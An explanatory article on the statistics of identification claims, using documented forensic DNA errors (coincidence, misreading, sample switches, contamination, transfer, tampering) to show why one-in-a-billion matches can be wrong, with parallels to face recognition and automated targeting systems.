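# Overconfident identification in autonomous systems and the lessons of forensic DNA errors

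## What does an identification claim say, and what do its numbers measure?

An identification claim is a claim that two things have the same source, for example that blood at a crime scene came from a particular suspect, or that a face on a security camera belongs to a particular person on a list. Forensic examiners have made such claims in court for over a century, based on fingerprints, handwriting and marks on bullets, and for most of that time they stated them as certainties. DNA profiling, which entered criminal casework in the mid-1980s, changed the practice by attaching a probability to each match. Computer systems now make similar claims about faces, and some armed forces use software to pick out people and objects as targets. These systems also attach numbers to their outputs. Numbers that look alike can measure different things, and someone who confuses them may badly misjudge how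 likely a match is to be correct.

### How a DNA match comes about

A forensic DNA profile is a short list of paired numbers. At certain places in the genome, called loci, a short sequence of DNA letters repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. A laboratory copies these stretches, measures their lengths and records two numbers for each locus, one from each parent. *Assessing the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (Puch-Solis, Roberts and colleagues, 2012), a guide for British judges and lawyers, gives an example that begins 14,15 at the locus D3, 16,17 at vWA and 9,11 at D16. A test usually covers fewer than two dozen loci. Those loci contain a few thousand of the genome's roughly three billion letters, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US standards institute NIST. So two people could share a profile even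 if only identical twins share a whole genome.

A sample from a single person shows one or two lengths at each locus. A mixture, such as a swab from a door handle that several people have touched, can show three or more, and the analyst has to judge how many people contributed and which lengths belong together. Very small samples make this harder, because true lengths can drop out and the copying process can add spurious ones. Butler and colleagues report that different laboratories get the same profile from a good single-source sample, but two decades of comparison exercises have shown wide variation in how laboratories interpret mixtures.

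When a suspect's profile matches the one from the scene, analysts usually then ask how rare the profile is. The random match probability (RMP) is the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile, and analysts calculate it locus by locus. Suppose the profile has 16 and 17 repeats at the locus D3. In a British sample of people classed as Caucasian, reported by Puch-Solis and colleagues, 216 of 874 copies of that locus had 16 repeats and 170 had 17, so the frequencies are 0.247 and 0.195. The 16 could come from the mother and the 17 from the father, or the reverse, so the chance of the pair is 2 × 0.247 × 0.195, or about one in ten. That is weak evidence by itself, but analysts treat the loci as independent and multiply their probabilities. Ten loci, each with a pair that one person in ten carries, give an RMP of one in ten billion.

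This is how a reference sample of a few hundred people can support a figure in the billions. Analysts also correct for the size of the sample and for shared ancestry within a population, and both corrections make the result less extreme. The figure applies only to unrelated people. If a stranger has a one in a billion chance of sharing a profile, a first cousin has a chance of around one in 100 million, and an identical twin is certain to share it.

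### How a machine match comes about

A face recognition system follows similar steps from sensor to decision. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes them. Software finds the face in an image, shrinks it to a small square (often 112 pixels on a side) and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Other code compares two templates and computes a comparison score, a number for how closely the faces resemble each other. If the score is above a decision threshold chosen by the system's owner, the system reports a match, which may open a gate or send an alert to a police officer.

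A comparison score is a number on a scale the developer picks, not the probability that two images show the same person. Scales in use include 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3, according to the National Academies report. Even on the first of these, a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97 percent chance that the faces belong to the same person. A low score does not show that they belong to different people either, since a blurred photograph can also produce one. The threshold for declaring a match is a choice about which errors to tolerate. Raising it gives fewer false positives (matches between different people) and more false negatives (failures to match the same person). Human examiners make a similar choice. *After Uniqueness* (2018), an article on forensic testimony in the journal *Judicature*, describes "identification" as an examiner's decision that the evidence is strong enough,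 and finds no generally accepted theory of how to make that decision.

What a match means also depends on how many comparisons went into it. In one-to-one comparison, or verification, the system checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many comparison it searches a list, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) associates mainly with investigations. Searching is simpler if the person is certain to be on the list, but usually that isn't certain. Identification is called open-set when the true source may be absent from the list, and Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* that this is the general case. A casino that checks its customers against a file of known cheats is doing open-set identification, and nearly all of those customers are absent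 from the file.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that such a search has two settings: the number of candidates to return and the threshold they must pass. If the person is not in the database, no candidate should pass. Police investigators commonly run the search with no threshold. The system then returns a full list of lookalikes even when the person is absent, and the officer who reviews them must decide whether any is a match. The search can lead investigators to someone they had no earlier reason to suspect, which is called a cold hit. Searches of DNA databases also produce cold hits.

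Headline accuracy figures can hide this problem. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots. But the photographs were good, and a search can return the correct entry only if the person is in the database. They also report that algorithms could not yet detect that a person was absent from the database without becoming worse at finding people who were present.

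### From a match to a probability

The random match probability (RMP) covers only coincidence. The false positive probability (FPP) is broader, and is the chance that a laboratory or system, through any kind of error, reports a match between two things that do not match. Such errors include swapped test tubes, misread charts and bad photographs.

Neither number is the chance that a particular match is false. If a camera with an FPP of 1% checks 1,000 passers-by, one of whom is on a watch list, it will raise about ten false alarms and at most one true one, so a reported match is right roughly one time in eleven. The false positive fallacy is to read that 1% as a 99% chance that a reported match is true. Lawyers call a similar mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Butler and colleagues illustrate it by pointing out that although a cow almost certainly has four legs, it doesn't follow that an animal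 with four legs is almost certainly a cow.

Getting from the evidence to the chance of a shared source requires two more quantities. The first, the likelihood ratio (LR), is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two samples share a source than if they do not. It is easy to calculate for a clean DNA profile from one person. A match is practically certain if the suspect left the sample, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the chance of a match if a stranger left it, which is the RMP. The LR is therefore 1 divided by the RMP, provided nobody has made a mistake. With mixtures, or with fingerprints that agree in some details and differ in others, the numerator may be well below 1, so an analyst who reports only an RMP leaves out half the comparison.

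Converting a comparison score into an LR requires extra data. *After Uniqueness* describes how a US Army forensic laboratory does this for fingerprints. Its software scores the resemblance between two prints, then uses a database to calculate how much more often a score like that occurs between prints of the same finger than between prints of different fingers. The result depends on the database and on the alternative hypothesis the analyst chooses. Butler and colleagues relay a textbook exercise in which one DNA mixture, typed at two loci, gave LRs ranging from 4,143 down to 8. The LR of 8 came from assuming that the other possible source was the suspect's brother. They conclude that experts assign LRs, and that no sample has a single true LR.

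The other quantity has nothing to do with the comparison. Prior odds are the odds of a shared source before anyone takes the match into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose the other evidence in a case gives a 20% chance that a suspect left the sample. The prior odds are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A match with an LR of 1,000 multiplies these odds by 1,000, giving 250 to 1. This is a probability of 250/251, or about 99.6%.

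Now give the same match a different starting point. The suspect is a cold hit, and before the search he was no likelier a source than any of 100,000 other people in his city. Prior odds of 1 to 100,000 become posterior odds of 1 to 100, and the probability is about 1%. The laboratory would report the same LR in both cases. *After Uniqueness* takes the point to its limit with a fresh bloodstain that matches Elvis Presley at an LR of one million. An examiner who starts from even odds that Elvis was the source ends up more than 99% sure of it, and one who accepts that he died in 1977 stays at zero. The article finds no starting assumption that is truly neutral, and it wants the examiner to leave the prior to the court. (There are statisticians who object even to handing over the LR, on the ground that it expresses the expert's own judgement and cannot simply become someone else's.)

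Other people can check a stated probability of identity over many cases. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that claims made at 90% are right nine times in ten. A system can rank candidates very well and still attach the wrong percentages to them. A well-calibrated system can also lose its calibration under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a system was tested in and those it is used in. Such shift is close to the norm for face recognition because, according to the National Academies, developers rarely train their models on images from the place where the system will run.

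### Whose is it, how did it get there, and who did the act?

Even a correct match does not show what the person did. Forensic scientists sort claims into levels. A source-level claim is about whose blood, DNA or face this is. An activity-level claim is about what that person did to leave the trace, and an offence-level claim is about whether the person committed the crime. In an example from Puch-Solis and colleagues, a suspect has fragments of glass on his clothes. The glass may well come from the broken window, but that does not show he broke it, since he might have walked past just after someone else did.

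The RMP and the LR for a DNA profile normally belong to the source level, and often to the level just below it, because a modern test can detect a few cells that nobody can trace to blood or any other fluid. A jury will draw different conclusions from "the victim's blood was on his jacket" and "the victim's DNA was on his jacket", and there are many more innocent explanations for the DNA. Butler and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the activity is usually much greater than uncertainty about the source. A court can learn nothing about the activity from a statistic in the billions. Butler and colleagues reserve the offence level for the judge or jury.

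Face recognition raises the same three questions, but their relative importance differs. Unlike DNA, a face cannot be transferred to a place its owner has never been, so a true match to genuine footage does place the person in front of the camera. It does not establish that the person committed a crime there. Military targeting can bypass the source question altogether. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the reported use of software that nominates a person as a target because data on their daily movements and habits resemble those of people already under suspicion. The output is a claim about what someone is, not about whether two samples share a source. That puts it closer to the offence level than to the source level, and it has no obvious equivalent of an RMP.

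### Advising and acting

How much this matters depends on the action that follows the match. An action is irreversible if its harm cannot be undone once the mistake is discovered. If a passport gate wrongly refuses a traveller, they can try again or walk to a desk. A wrongful arrest is partly reversible, because the police can release the person but cannot give back the weeks in a cell or, perhaps, the job. Killing someone is fully irreversible.

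The effect of a wrong match also depends on whether a person or the system itself acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguish decision support systems, which supply information to people who choose targets, from autonomous weapons, which once activated can select targets and apply force without further human intervention. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision support system does harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

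Human confirmation, which requires a person to approve a system's identification before it is acted on, is meant to be the safeguard. Its known weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The system can also abstain, meaning that it declines to identify or act, or passes the case to a person. If a machine fires or locks a door whenever a score passes a threshold, no juror supplies the prior odds, so whoever set the threshold has assumed some, knowingly or not.

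The same machine can advise an operator or act on its own. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Both modes use the same radar and software, so both are subject to the same errors about what is in the sky.

How did DNA matches with odds of millions or billions to one implicate innocent people? Can machines that identify faces, people and military targets fail in the same way? If so, how should such a system report its uncertainty before it takes an irreversible action, and can calibration and human confirmation become binding requirements?

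## How has DNA evidence identified the wrong person?

DNA matches have pointed to innocent people, but few of the documented cases were caused by coincidence. Coincidence is the only source of error that the random match probability (RMP) covers. More often, an analyst misread a DNA mixture, a technician switched two samples, DNA from one case contaminated the evidence in another, or somebody unknowingly carried a person's DNA to a crime scene. At least one analyst altered her results on purpose. The RMP can be just as low in these cases as in a correct match.

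### Coincidence and misreading

In 1999 British police charged Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old from Swindon, with a burglary in Bolton, about 175 miles away. DNA from the scene matched his profile in the national database, which had held it since a domestic dispute four years earlier. The reported chance of a coincidental match was one in 37 million. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease and could not walk more than ten metres without help. The forensic geneticist Peter Gill writes in The Justice Gap's *How misuse of DNA evidence has led to miscarriages of justice* that Easton spent several months in custody before his solicitor persuaded the police to retest the DNA.

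The match was based on only six loci, according to Scoop's *UK DNA Mismatch*, a news report from early 2000, and a second test at ten loci ruled Easton out. The figure of one in 37 million may well have been accurate, but it applies to a comparison with one person, and the computer had compared the burglar's profile with 666,000 people. If the burglar was not among them, the chance that somebody would match anyway was about 666,000 in 37 million, or one in 56. Hundreds of such searches would probably produce a few false hits. Testing more loci makes false hits much rarer but does not address the other causes of misidentification.

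In 1993, a misread DNA test led a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, to convict Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl. The girl had identified him, and a laboratory reported that his DNA type matched the semen. An analyst also testified that hairs from the scene resembled Durham's, with features he had seen in "less than 5 percent" of samples, according to the Innocence Project's *Timothy Durham*. Eleven witnesses placed Durham in another state at the time, and he had signed for purchases in Dallas. The prosecution argued that he could have committed the crime and then driven the 260 miles. The jury recommended 3,220 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 3,120.

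The DNA test looked at a single gene. Before testing semen from a victim's body, a laboratory has to separate the sperm from her own cells, and in this case the separation was incomplete. Suppose the victim carries variant 1 of the gene and the rapist carries variant 2. A mixture of their DNA shows both variants, as would a sample from one man with variants 1 and 2. The laboratory mistook a mixture of this kind for one man's profile, and Durham happened to have that combination. An RMP would have given the rarity of the combination among men, which was irrelevant because the rapist did not have it. In 1996, at the Innocence Project's request, another laboratory retested the evidence and excluded Durham. He left prison the next year, about four years after the verdict.

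Laboratories now have better tests, but they also see more mixtures because they can profile much smaller traces. *The danger of DNA*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2005 exercise in which American laboratories analysed the same mixture. Their estimates of how common the contributors' profiles were ranged from one person in 400,000 to one in a quadrillion, though a juror would probably find either number conclusive.

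### Switched samples

In November 2001 a masked man with a baseball bat robbed a woman in her Las Vegas home and forced her to drive to a cash machine. Police stopped two cousins nearby, Dwayne Jackson, 18, and Howard Grissom, 15, and found a hooded sweatshirt and a ski mask in a car. Both denied the robbery and gave DNA samples. The police laboratory reported that Jackson's DNA matched the clothing, but a technician had put each cousin's DNA in the other's vial, and the DNA on the clothing was Grissom's, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas police reveal DNA error put wrong man in prison*.

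Nobody could have detected this from an RMP, because the profile from the sweatshirt did match the profile from the tube with Jackson's name on it, and would have matched just as well at twenty loci as at ten. Jackson told his lawyer that he was innocent, but he faced a possible life sentence. According to an opinion article in The New York Times, he was advised that a jury would most likely believe the DNA over him. He pleaded guilty in 2003, so no trial tested the evidence, and he spent nearly four years in prison.

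The police could have found the error in 2008, when Grissom entered a Nevada prison for another robbery and gave a DNA sample. But the laboratory compared prisoners' profiles only with evidence from open cases, and it missed the match because it counted the 2001 robbery as solved. Grissom got out in 2010, and within three months California police arrested him for the kidnapping and stabbing of a woman. The national database, which also covered solved cases, then linked him to the sweatshirt. The Las Vegas Sun's *Metro reviewing DNA cases after error led to wrongful conviction* (2011) reports that the police took seven months to confirm the switch and began reviewing more than 200 other cases from the same technician. Jackson settled for $1.5 million.

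Staff at this laboratory had also mixed up the samples of Lazaro Sotolusson, a jail inmate, and the cellmate who had accused him of sexual assault. The cellmate's profile, now under Sotolusson's name, matched evidence from two unsolved rapes, and prosecutors charged Sotolusson with both. The Las Vegas Sun's *DNA mixup found, rape cases dropped* reported that prosecutors dropped the charges after a defence expert found the error. The laboratory then checked all its samples for similar clerical mistakes, but it missed the error in Jackson's case because the vial was correctly labelled and the mistake was in the DNA it contained.

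### Contamination

Contamination can produce a false match even when every label is correct. The case with the fullest public record began with a spitting incident in Exeter. On 6 October 2011, LGC Forensics, a private British laboratory, used a new robot to extract DNA from Adam Scott's saliva. A few days later, the laboratory processed swabs from a rape victim in Manchester in the same way.

The robot mixed each sample with chemicals in one cell of a disposable plastic tray. It took fresh trays from a box, and once the box was empty, a technician moved it to the next drawer to collect the used ones. The box was not marked as waste, and at some point a technician loaded a stack of used trays as if they were new. One of the Manchester swabs then went into a cell that still held traces of Scott's saliva. Andrew Rennison, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator at the time, confirmed this in *Report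 into the circumstances of a complaint* (2012) from the robot's records, which showed the saliva and the swab in the same cell position.

Semen from five of the six swabs gave only the profile of the woman's boyfriend. The sixth gave a mixture of the boyfriend and an unknown man, and the database matched the unknown man to Scott at 17 of 20 values. LGC put the chance that an unrelated person would match at about one in a billion. The match correctly identified whose DNA was in the tube, but the laboratory's reporting officer later went further and found "strong scientific support" for the view that Scott had had sex with the woman. She weighed this against the alternative that he had never been to Manchester and did not know the woman. If that was true, contamination was the obvious explanation for the match, but LGC did not consider it until the end of February 2012.

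The laboratory had already missed two warnings. On 11 October staff noticed that someone had reused a different stack of trays, but they did not look back far enough for earlier instances. The next day the reporting officer learned by email that the blank control in the rape batch, a sample that should contain no DNA, had shown a strong profile. The blank contained traces from a Wiltshire case that had shared a batch with Scott's saliva, but the sender attributed the profile to something like a single dirty tube or pipette.

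Greater Manchester Police charged Scott on 23 October on DNA evidence alone. He denied having been in Manchester. On 12 December, phone records showed that his phone had been in Plymouth a few hours after the rape, and the detective leading the case began to press for more tests. The first retest took until 27 February and confirmed that the DNA was Scott's, because the laboratory had tested the same contaminated extract again. When it tested the swabs themselves, it did not find his DNA. Prosecutors dropped the case on 7 March 2012, after Scott had been in custody for four and a half months.

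LGC then compared the roughly 26,000 samples that had gone through the new process, looking for profiles that turned up where they should not. It found no other contamination, and Rennison and two organisations audited the check. This is good evidence about one process over seven months, but the check would miss contamination by DNA from outside these samples. One known false accusation in 26,000 samples is a low rate, but it is nearly 40,000 times one in a billion. Accreditation did not prevent the error, although assessors had approved the robotic method on paper in 2010 and found it satisfactory on a visit in May 2011.

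Rennison thought Scott's case would probably have collapsed before trial for lack of other evidence, but Farah Jama's went to trial. The evidence scholar David Kaye (2012), in *Have DNA Databases Produced False Convictions?*, looked for false convictions that began with a database search, and the Australian legal scholar Jeremy Gans supplied Jama's in a comment. Medical staff in Melbourne had examined a woman found unconscious in a nightclub toilet, and a swab yielded a single sperm and some fragments. The profile matched Jama, a teenager whose DNA police held because of an unrelated allegation, since withdrawn. The jury convicted him in 2008, although his whole family gave him an alibi.

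Before his appeal, prosecutors realised that the woman from the nightclub had gone to the same rape crisis centre a day after the woman behind the withdrawn allegation, who had Jama's semen in her hair. The same doctor had seen both. Gans concludes that the swab almost certainly picked up Jama's DNA at the centre, and that there was almost certainly no rape. Jama had spent a year in prison for a crime that was suspected because of the DNA match.

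Contamination can also happen before evidence is collected. In 2008 German detectives were hunting the "Phantom of Heilbronn", a supposed serial killer and thief whose DNA had turned up at 40 crime scenes in Germany, France and Austria. The crimes included the murder of a police officer and the burglary of a caravan, and the detectives found nothing but the DNA to connect them. The journalist Katie Worth reports in *Framed for Murder by His Own DNA* (2018) that they spent more than 16,000 hours on the search. The DNA came from a worker at the factory that made the police's swabs. Each new match must have seemed to confirm the earlier ones, but they all came from contaminated swabs.

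Even a match that seems impossible does not always prove contamination. In 2005 a Michigan jury convicted Gary Leiterman of a murder nearly four decades old after DNA on the victim's stockings matched his. A drop of blood on her hand matched another man, who had been four years old when she died. The state laboratory had handled samples from both men for other cases at about the same time as the murder evidence. A defence expert said contamination was the most likely explanation, while the prosecutor suggested that the child might have been at the scene with a nosebleed. There was other evidence against Leiterman, including handwriting and a gun similar to the murder weapon, so contamination alone would not prove him innocent.

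### Transfer

DNA can also implicate someone who was never at the crime scene, even when the laboratory makes no mistake. One night in November 2012, a group of men broke into the California mansion of Raveesh Kumra, an investor, and gagged him with tape, which suffocated him. The county laboratory searched the state database for unknown DNA profiles from the scene and found three matches. Phone records placed two of the matched men near the house, and juries later convicted both. The third match, to DNA from Kumra's fingernails, was for Lukis Anderson, a 26-year-old homeless man from San Jose. Prosecutors charged him with murder, and he faced a possible death sentence.

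The profile was Anderson's, so any RMP for the match would have been sound. In forensic terms, the source-level claim was true, but the activity-level claim, that Anderson had struggled with Kumra, was false. The police had no other evidence that placed him at the house, but they soon had a theory of how he was involved. He had once been in jail with a friend of another suspect, and the friend's ankle monitor showed that the friend had visited Anderson's neighbourhood two days before the killing. An officer told Anderson that he had never seen a DNA hit be wrong. Anderson, who drank heavily and had memory problems, wondered whether he had done it.

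Anderson's public defender, Kelley Kulick, had ordered his medical records in case she needed to plead for leniency. They showed that an ambulance had taken him to hospital that evening, nearly unconscious, after he drank the equivalent of 21 beers. The hospital admitted him at 10:45 pm, and he stayed in bed there all night. The killers had been in the house between 11:30 pm and 1:30 am. Officials looked for contamination in the laboratory and found none, then supposed that Anderson and Kumra must have met in the days before. The lead detective then noticed that the same two paramedics had picked up Anderson and attended to Kumra about three hours later. Everyone involved now accepts that the paramedics carried the DNA, perhaps on a finger clip that measures blood oxygen, though nobody has established the exact route. Anderson spent almost half a year in jail and got no compensation.

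Experiments suggest that people's DNA often ends up on things they never touched. In one Australian study that Worth describes, volunteers shared a jug of juice for 20 minutes without touching each other. Half ended up with someone else's DNA on a hand, and a third of the glasses carried DNA from people who had not touched them. About one person in five has other people's DNA on or under their fingernails. *When DNA Implicates the Innocent*, in Scientific American, reports an experiment in which people shook hands and then used a steak knife. In a fifth of the samples, the main source of the DNA on the knife was someone who had never touched it. These laboratory results show that DNA transfers easily, but they don't measure how often this misleads the police.

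Indirect DNA transfer is also hard to prove. In 2011 a database search matched David Butler, a Liverpool taxi driver, to DNA on the fingernails of a woman murdered six years earlier. Butler had a condition that made him shed a lot of skin, and his defence suggested that his skin cells had reached her through something he had handled. He spent eight months in jail before a jury acquitted him. Gill suggests banknotes may have carried the cells, while Worth suggests the real murderer may have ridden in Butler's cab. The jury did not need to decide whether either explanation was true.

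### Tampering

On 8 September 2026 a judge sentenced Yvonne Woods, a former DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, to ten years in prison. She had pleaded guilty to perjury, forgery, cybercrime and attempting to influence a public servant, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). Investigators said she told them she had changed data to finish cases faster.

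Most of the known damage was probably missed matches rather than false ones. *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* (Gionet and McRae, 2026, CBS News) reports investigators' allegations that in more than 30 sexual assault cases, the analyst deleted values and reported no male DNA when there was some, or when there were signs of contamination that called for a retest. Hiding a man's DNA can protect a guilty person, but it can also hurt an innocent defendant if the DNA would have pointed to someone else. Deleting signs of contamination also removes the kind of warning that LGC had in Scott's case.

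A colleague questioned Woods's work as early as 2014, and in 2018 the bureau took her off DNA cases for a time after she was accused of manipulating data. The investigation that ended her career began only in 2023, when an intern noticed missing information in one of her old cases. The state has had to review hundreds of cases, at a cost that could exceed $11 million. One man, Michael Clark, left prison in 2025 after 12 years when his murder conviction was overturned. The local prosecutor said the DNA was not the only problem with that case, and his office planned to try Clark again, so it is not an established case of a false match. In two other homicide cases, prosecutors accepted lighter sentences because they feared Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals. CBS News' *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has since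 alleged a cover-up lasting years.

Someone who altered the data files themselves might not leave the kind of gaps that an intern could find in Woods's work. In August 2026 Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reported that researchers had changed files from the software that most American crime laboratories use, and that the software gave no warning. The weakness has probably existed since 1995. An attacker would need access to a laboratory's servers. The manufacturer, Thermo Fisher Scientific, knows of no case in which anyone has exploited the weakness, but that is only weak reassurance if tampering leaves no trace. The company has added digital signatures so that customers can check whether new files are intact, but this does not help much with older files.

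### What exposed the errors

Easton, Scott and Anderson all had evidence from outside the laboratory that they had been somewhere else. Darrell Harris, whom New York police arrested over a burglary in December 2018, also had an alibi in New Jersey, which helped to clear him. He lost his airport job and paid a lawyer $25,000. A technician had contaminated the sample, according to Criminal Legal News' *DNA Database of NYC's Chief Medical Examiner Plagued with Errors*. The match statistic did not indicate a problem in any of the four cases.

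Durham and Jama both had alibis, but their juries believed the DNA. A new test cleared Durham, and Jama was cleared after someone noticed that two women had seen the same doctor. Database searches can correct wrong identifications as well as cause them. One cleared Jackson, but only because the real robber, his cousin, committed another serious crime and was arrested in another state.

People who cannot show where they were, probably including many suspects in old cases, are therefore likely to be missing from the record. Police arrested Jerry Bellamy in New Jersey in 2004 for a murder committed 36 years earlier, and few people could account for a night that long ago. He went free after two years because investigators found that his sample, which was in the same laboratory for another case, had contaminated the evidence. Suspects who plead guilty may be missing too. A lawyer for one of Anderson's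 co-defendants told Worth that if nobody had found the hospital records, he would not have been surprised if Anderson had taken a deal.

Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Gill told Worth that for every miscarriage of justice that comes to light there must be a dozen that do not, but he gave no count to support this. The district attorney in Anderson's county called the case very unusual and said his office had not come across another. That is also weak evidence, because an innocent man in Anderson's position without a hospital record would have looked guilty. Measured error rates are a separate and harder question. The table sorts the main documented cases by cause.

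| Cause | What goes wrong | Cases | Does the RMP cover it? | What exposed it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Two people share the tested part of a profile | Easton | Yes, for a single comparison; a database search raises the chance | Alibi and illness, then a test at more loci | Several months in custody |
| Misreading | An analyst takes a mixture for one person's profile | Durham | No | A new DNA test, after the jury had rejected his alibi | About four years in prison |
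| Switch | One person's DNA goes under another's name | Jackson, Sotolusson | No | A database match to Jackson's cousin; a defence expert for Sotolusson | Nearly four years in prison for Jackson, and further crimes by the real robber |
| Contamination | Stray DNA gets into the evidence | Scott, Jama, the "Phantom" | No | Phone records for Scott; a chance link between two examinations for Jama; a trail to the swab factory for the "Phantom" | Four and a half months in custody for Scott, a year in prison for Jama, 16,000 hours of police work on the "Phantom" |
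| Transfer | Someone or something carries a person's DNA to the scene | Anderson | No | Hospital records, then the paramedics' names | Almost half a year in jail |
| Tampering | Someone alters or deletes data | Woods | No | An intern who noticed missing data | Hundreds of cases to review, possibly more than $11 million |

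## Why can a one-in-a-billion match still be wrong?

A match statistic of one in a billion nearly rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out laboratory errors such as a reused tray, a switched vial or a misread mixture. One formula gives the probability of a false match from either coincidence or laboratory error, and the result depends almost entirely on the larger of the two probabilities.

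### One formula for two kinds of error

If nobody makes a mistake, the likelihood ratio (LR) for a clean DNA profile is 1 divided by the random match probability (RMP). Allowing for mistakes changes the denominator, which is the chance of a reported match if the suspect did not leave the sample.

If someone else left the sample, the laboratory could report a match for either of two reasons. The other person may happen to share the suspect's profile, which has a probability equal to the RMP. Otherwise the profiles differ, and the laboratory reports a match only if something goes wrong, which has a probability equal to the false positive probability (FPP). Adding the two together gives the denominator:

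LR = 1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken published this result in 2003, and *False positives in DNA identification 3*, a post on a statistics blog, shows the algebra. The derivation assumes that the laboratory never misses a true match and is as likely to report a coincidental match as any other true match. Allowing for missed matches would make the LR a little smaller.

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a reported match if the suspect is the source of the DNA by the probability of a reported match if someone else is. The second probability cannot be smaller than the laboratory's false positive probability, so the ratio cannot be larger than 1 divided by the false positive probability. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons of different profiles, a one-in-a-billion profile has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Testing more loci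 could reduce the random match probability to one in a trillion, but the likelihood ratio would still be about 1,000.

Suppose the police know that one of 1,001 men in a town left a bloodstain, and have no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. The prior odds for each man are 1 to 1,000. They test everyone, and the profile has a random match probability of one in a billion. If the laboratory never makes a mistake, the 1,000 innocent men will produce a false match in about one in a million investigations, and the odds that a matching man is the source are a million to 1. If the laboratory's false positive probability is 1 in 10,000, the innocent men produce on average a tenth of a false match for each true one, and the odds fall to 10 to 1. At 1 in 1,000, there is one false match for each true one, so the odds are even. At 1 in 100, there are ten false matches for each true one,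 so a man who matches is probably innocent, even though the random match probability is still one in a billion.

The table gives the odds for other starting points, and for a much commoner profile.

| RMP | FPP | LR | Posterior odds from prior odds of 2 to 1 | From 1 to 10 | From 1 to 100 | From 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0 | 1 billion | 2 billion to 1 | 100 million to 1 | 10 million to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
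| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 100 | 200 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 909 | 1,818 to 1 | 91 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
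| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 91 | 182 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 11 |

At a false positive probability of 1 in 100, the one-in-a-billion profile has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the one-in-a-thousand profile has a likelihood ratio of 91, so making a profile a million times rarer barely raises the ratio. False positives matter far more for the rarer profile. Raising the false positive probability from zero to 1 in 10,000 divides its likelihood ratio by 100,000, but lowers the more common profile's by less than a tenth.

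Ignoring the false positive probability (FPP) can make the rest of the evidence look irrelevant. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, argued that prior odds often make no practical difference. With a likelihood ratio (LR) of 100 million, a jury would reach the same conclusion from prior odds of 1 to 20 as from 20 to 1. That is correct under the chapter's stated assumption that the laboratory has made no error. With an FPP of 1 in 1,000, the LR is only 1,000, and the same prior odds lead to odds of 50 to 1 and 20,000 to 1 that the suspect is the source. Odds of 50 to 1 leave about a 2% chance that the suspect is not the source, and a good alibi could easily outweigh them.

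The FPP in the formula is the chance of an error that would produce this particular match, which can differ a lot from a laboratory's overall error rate. For example, switching two samples will often destroy a true match rather than create a false one. Repeating the test can help. If two tests each have an FPP of 1 in 100 and their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false match is 1 in 10,000. But the first retest in Adam Scott's case used the same contaminated extract, so it was bound to repeat the mistake.

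### Two fallacies

Identifying a culprit from a laboratory report takes two inferences, each with its own fallacy. The first is that the reported match is real, and the second is that the person who matches is the source of the DNA.

The false positive fallacy concerns the first step. It confuses the chance that a laboratory reports a match when the profiles differ with the chance that a reported match is wrong. For the camera that checked 1,000 passers-by, the first chance was 1% and the second was about 91%.

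The prosecutor's fallacy concerns the second step, and people can commit it even if the laboratory makes no errors. It confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, illustrate it with a murder on an island of 101 people, where the murderer has left a trace of a type found in 0.4% of people. The police arrest an islander at random, and he has that type. The prosecutor says the suspect is 99.6% certain to be guilty. But the other 100 islanders include, on average, 0.4 people of the same type, so the chance that the suspect is the murderer is 1/1.4, or about 71%.

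The same mistake occurs outside identification. Mortera and Dawid cite the trial of Sally Clark, whom a British jury convicted of killing her two babies after a medical witness put the chance of two natural deaths at one in 73 million. That figure was unsound, but even a sound one would not have been the chance that she was innocent. To judge that, the jury needed to compare the chance of two natural deaths with the chance that a mother would kill two babies, which is also tiny.

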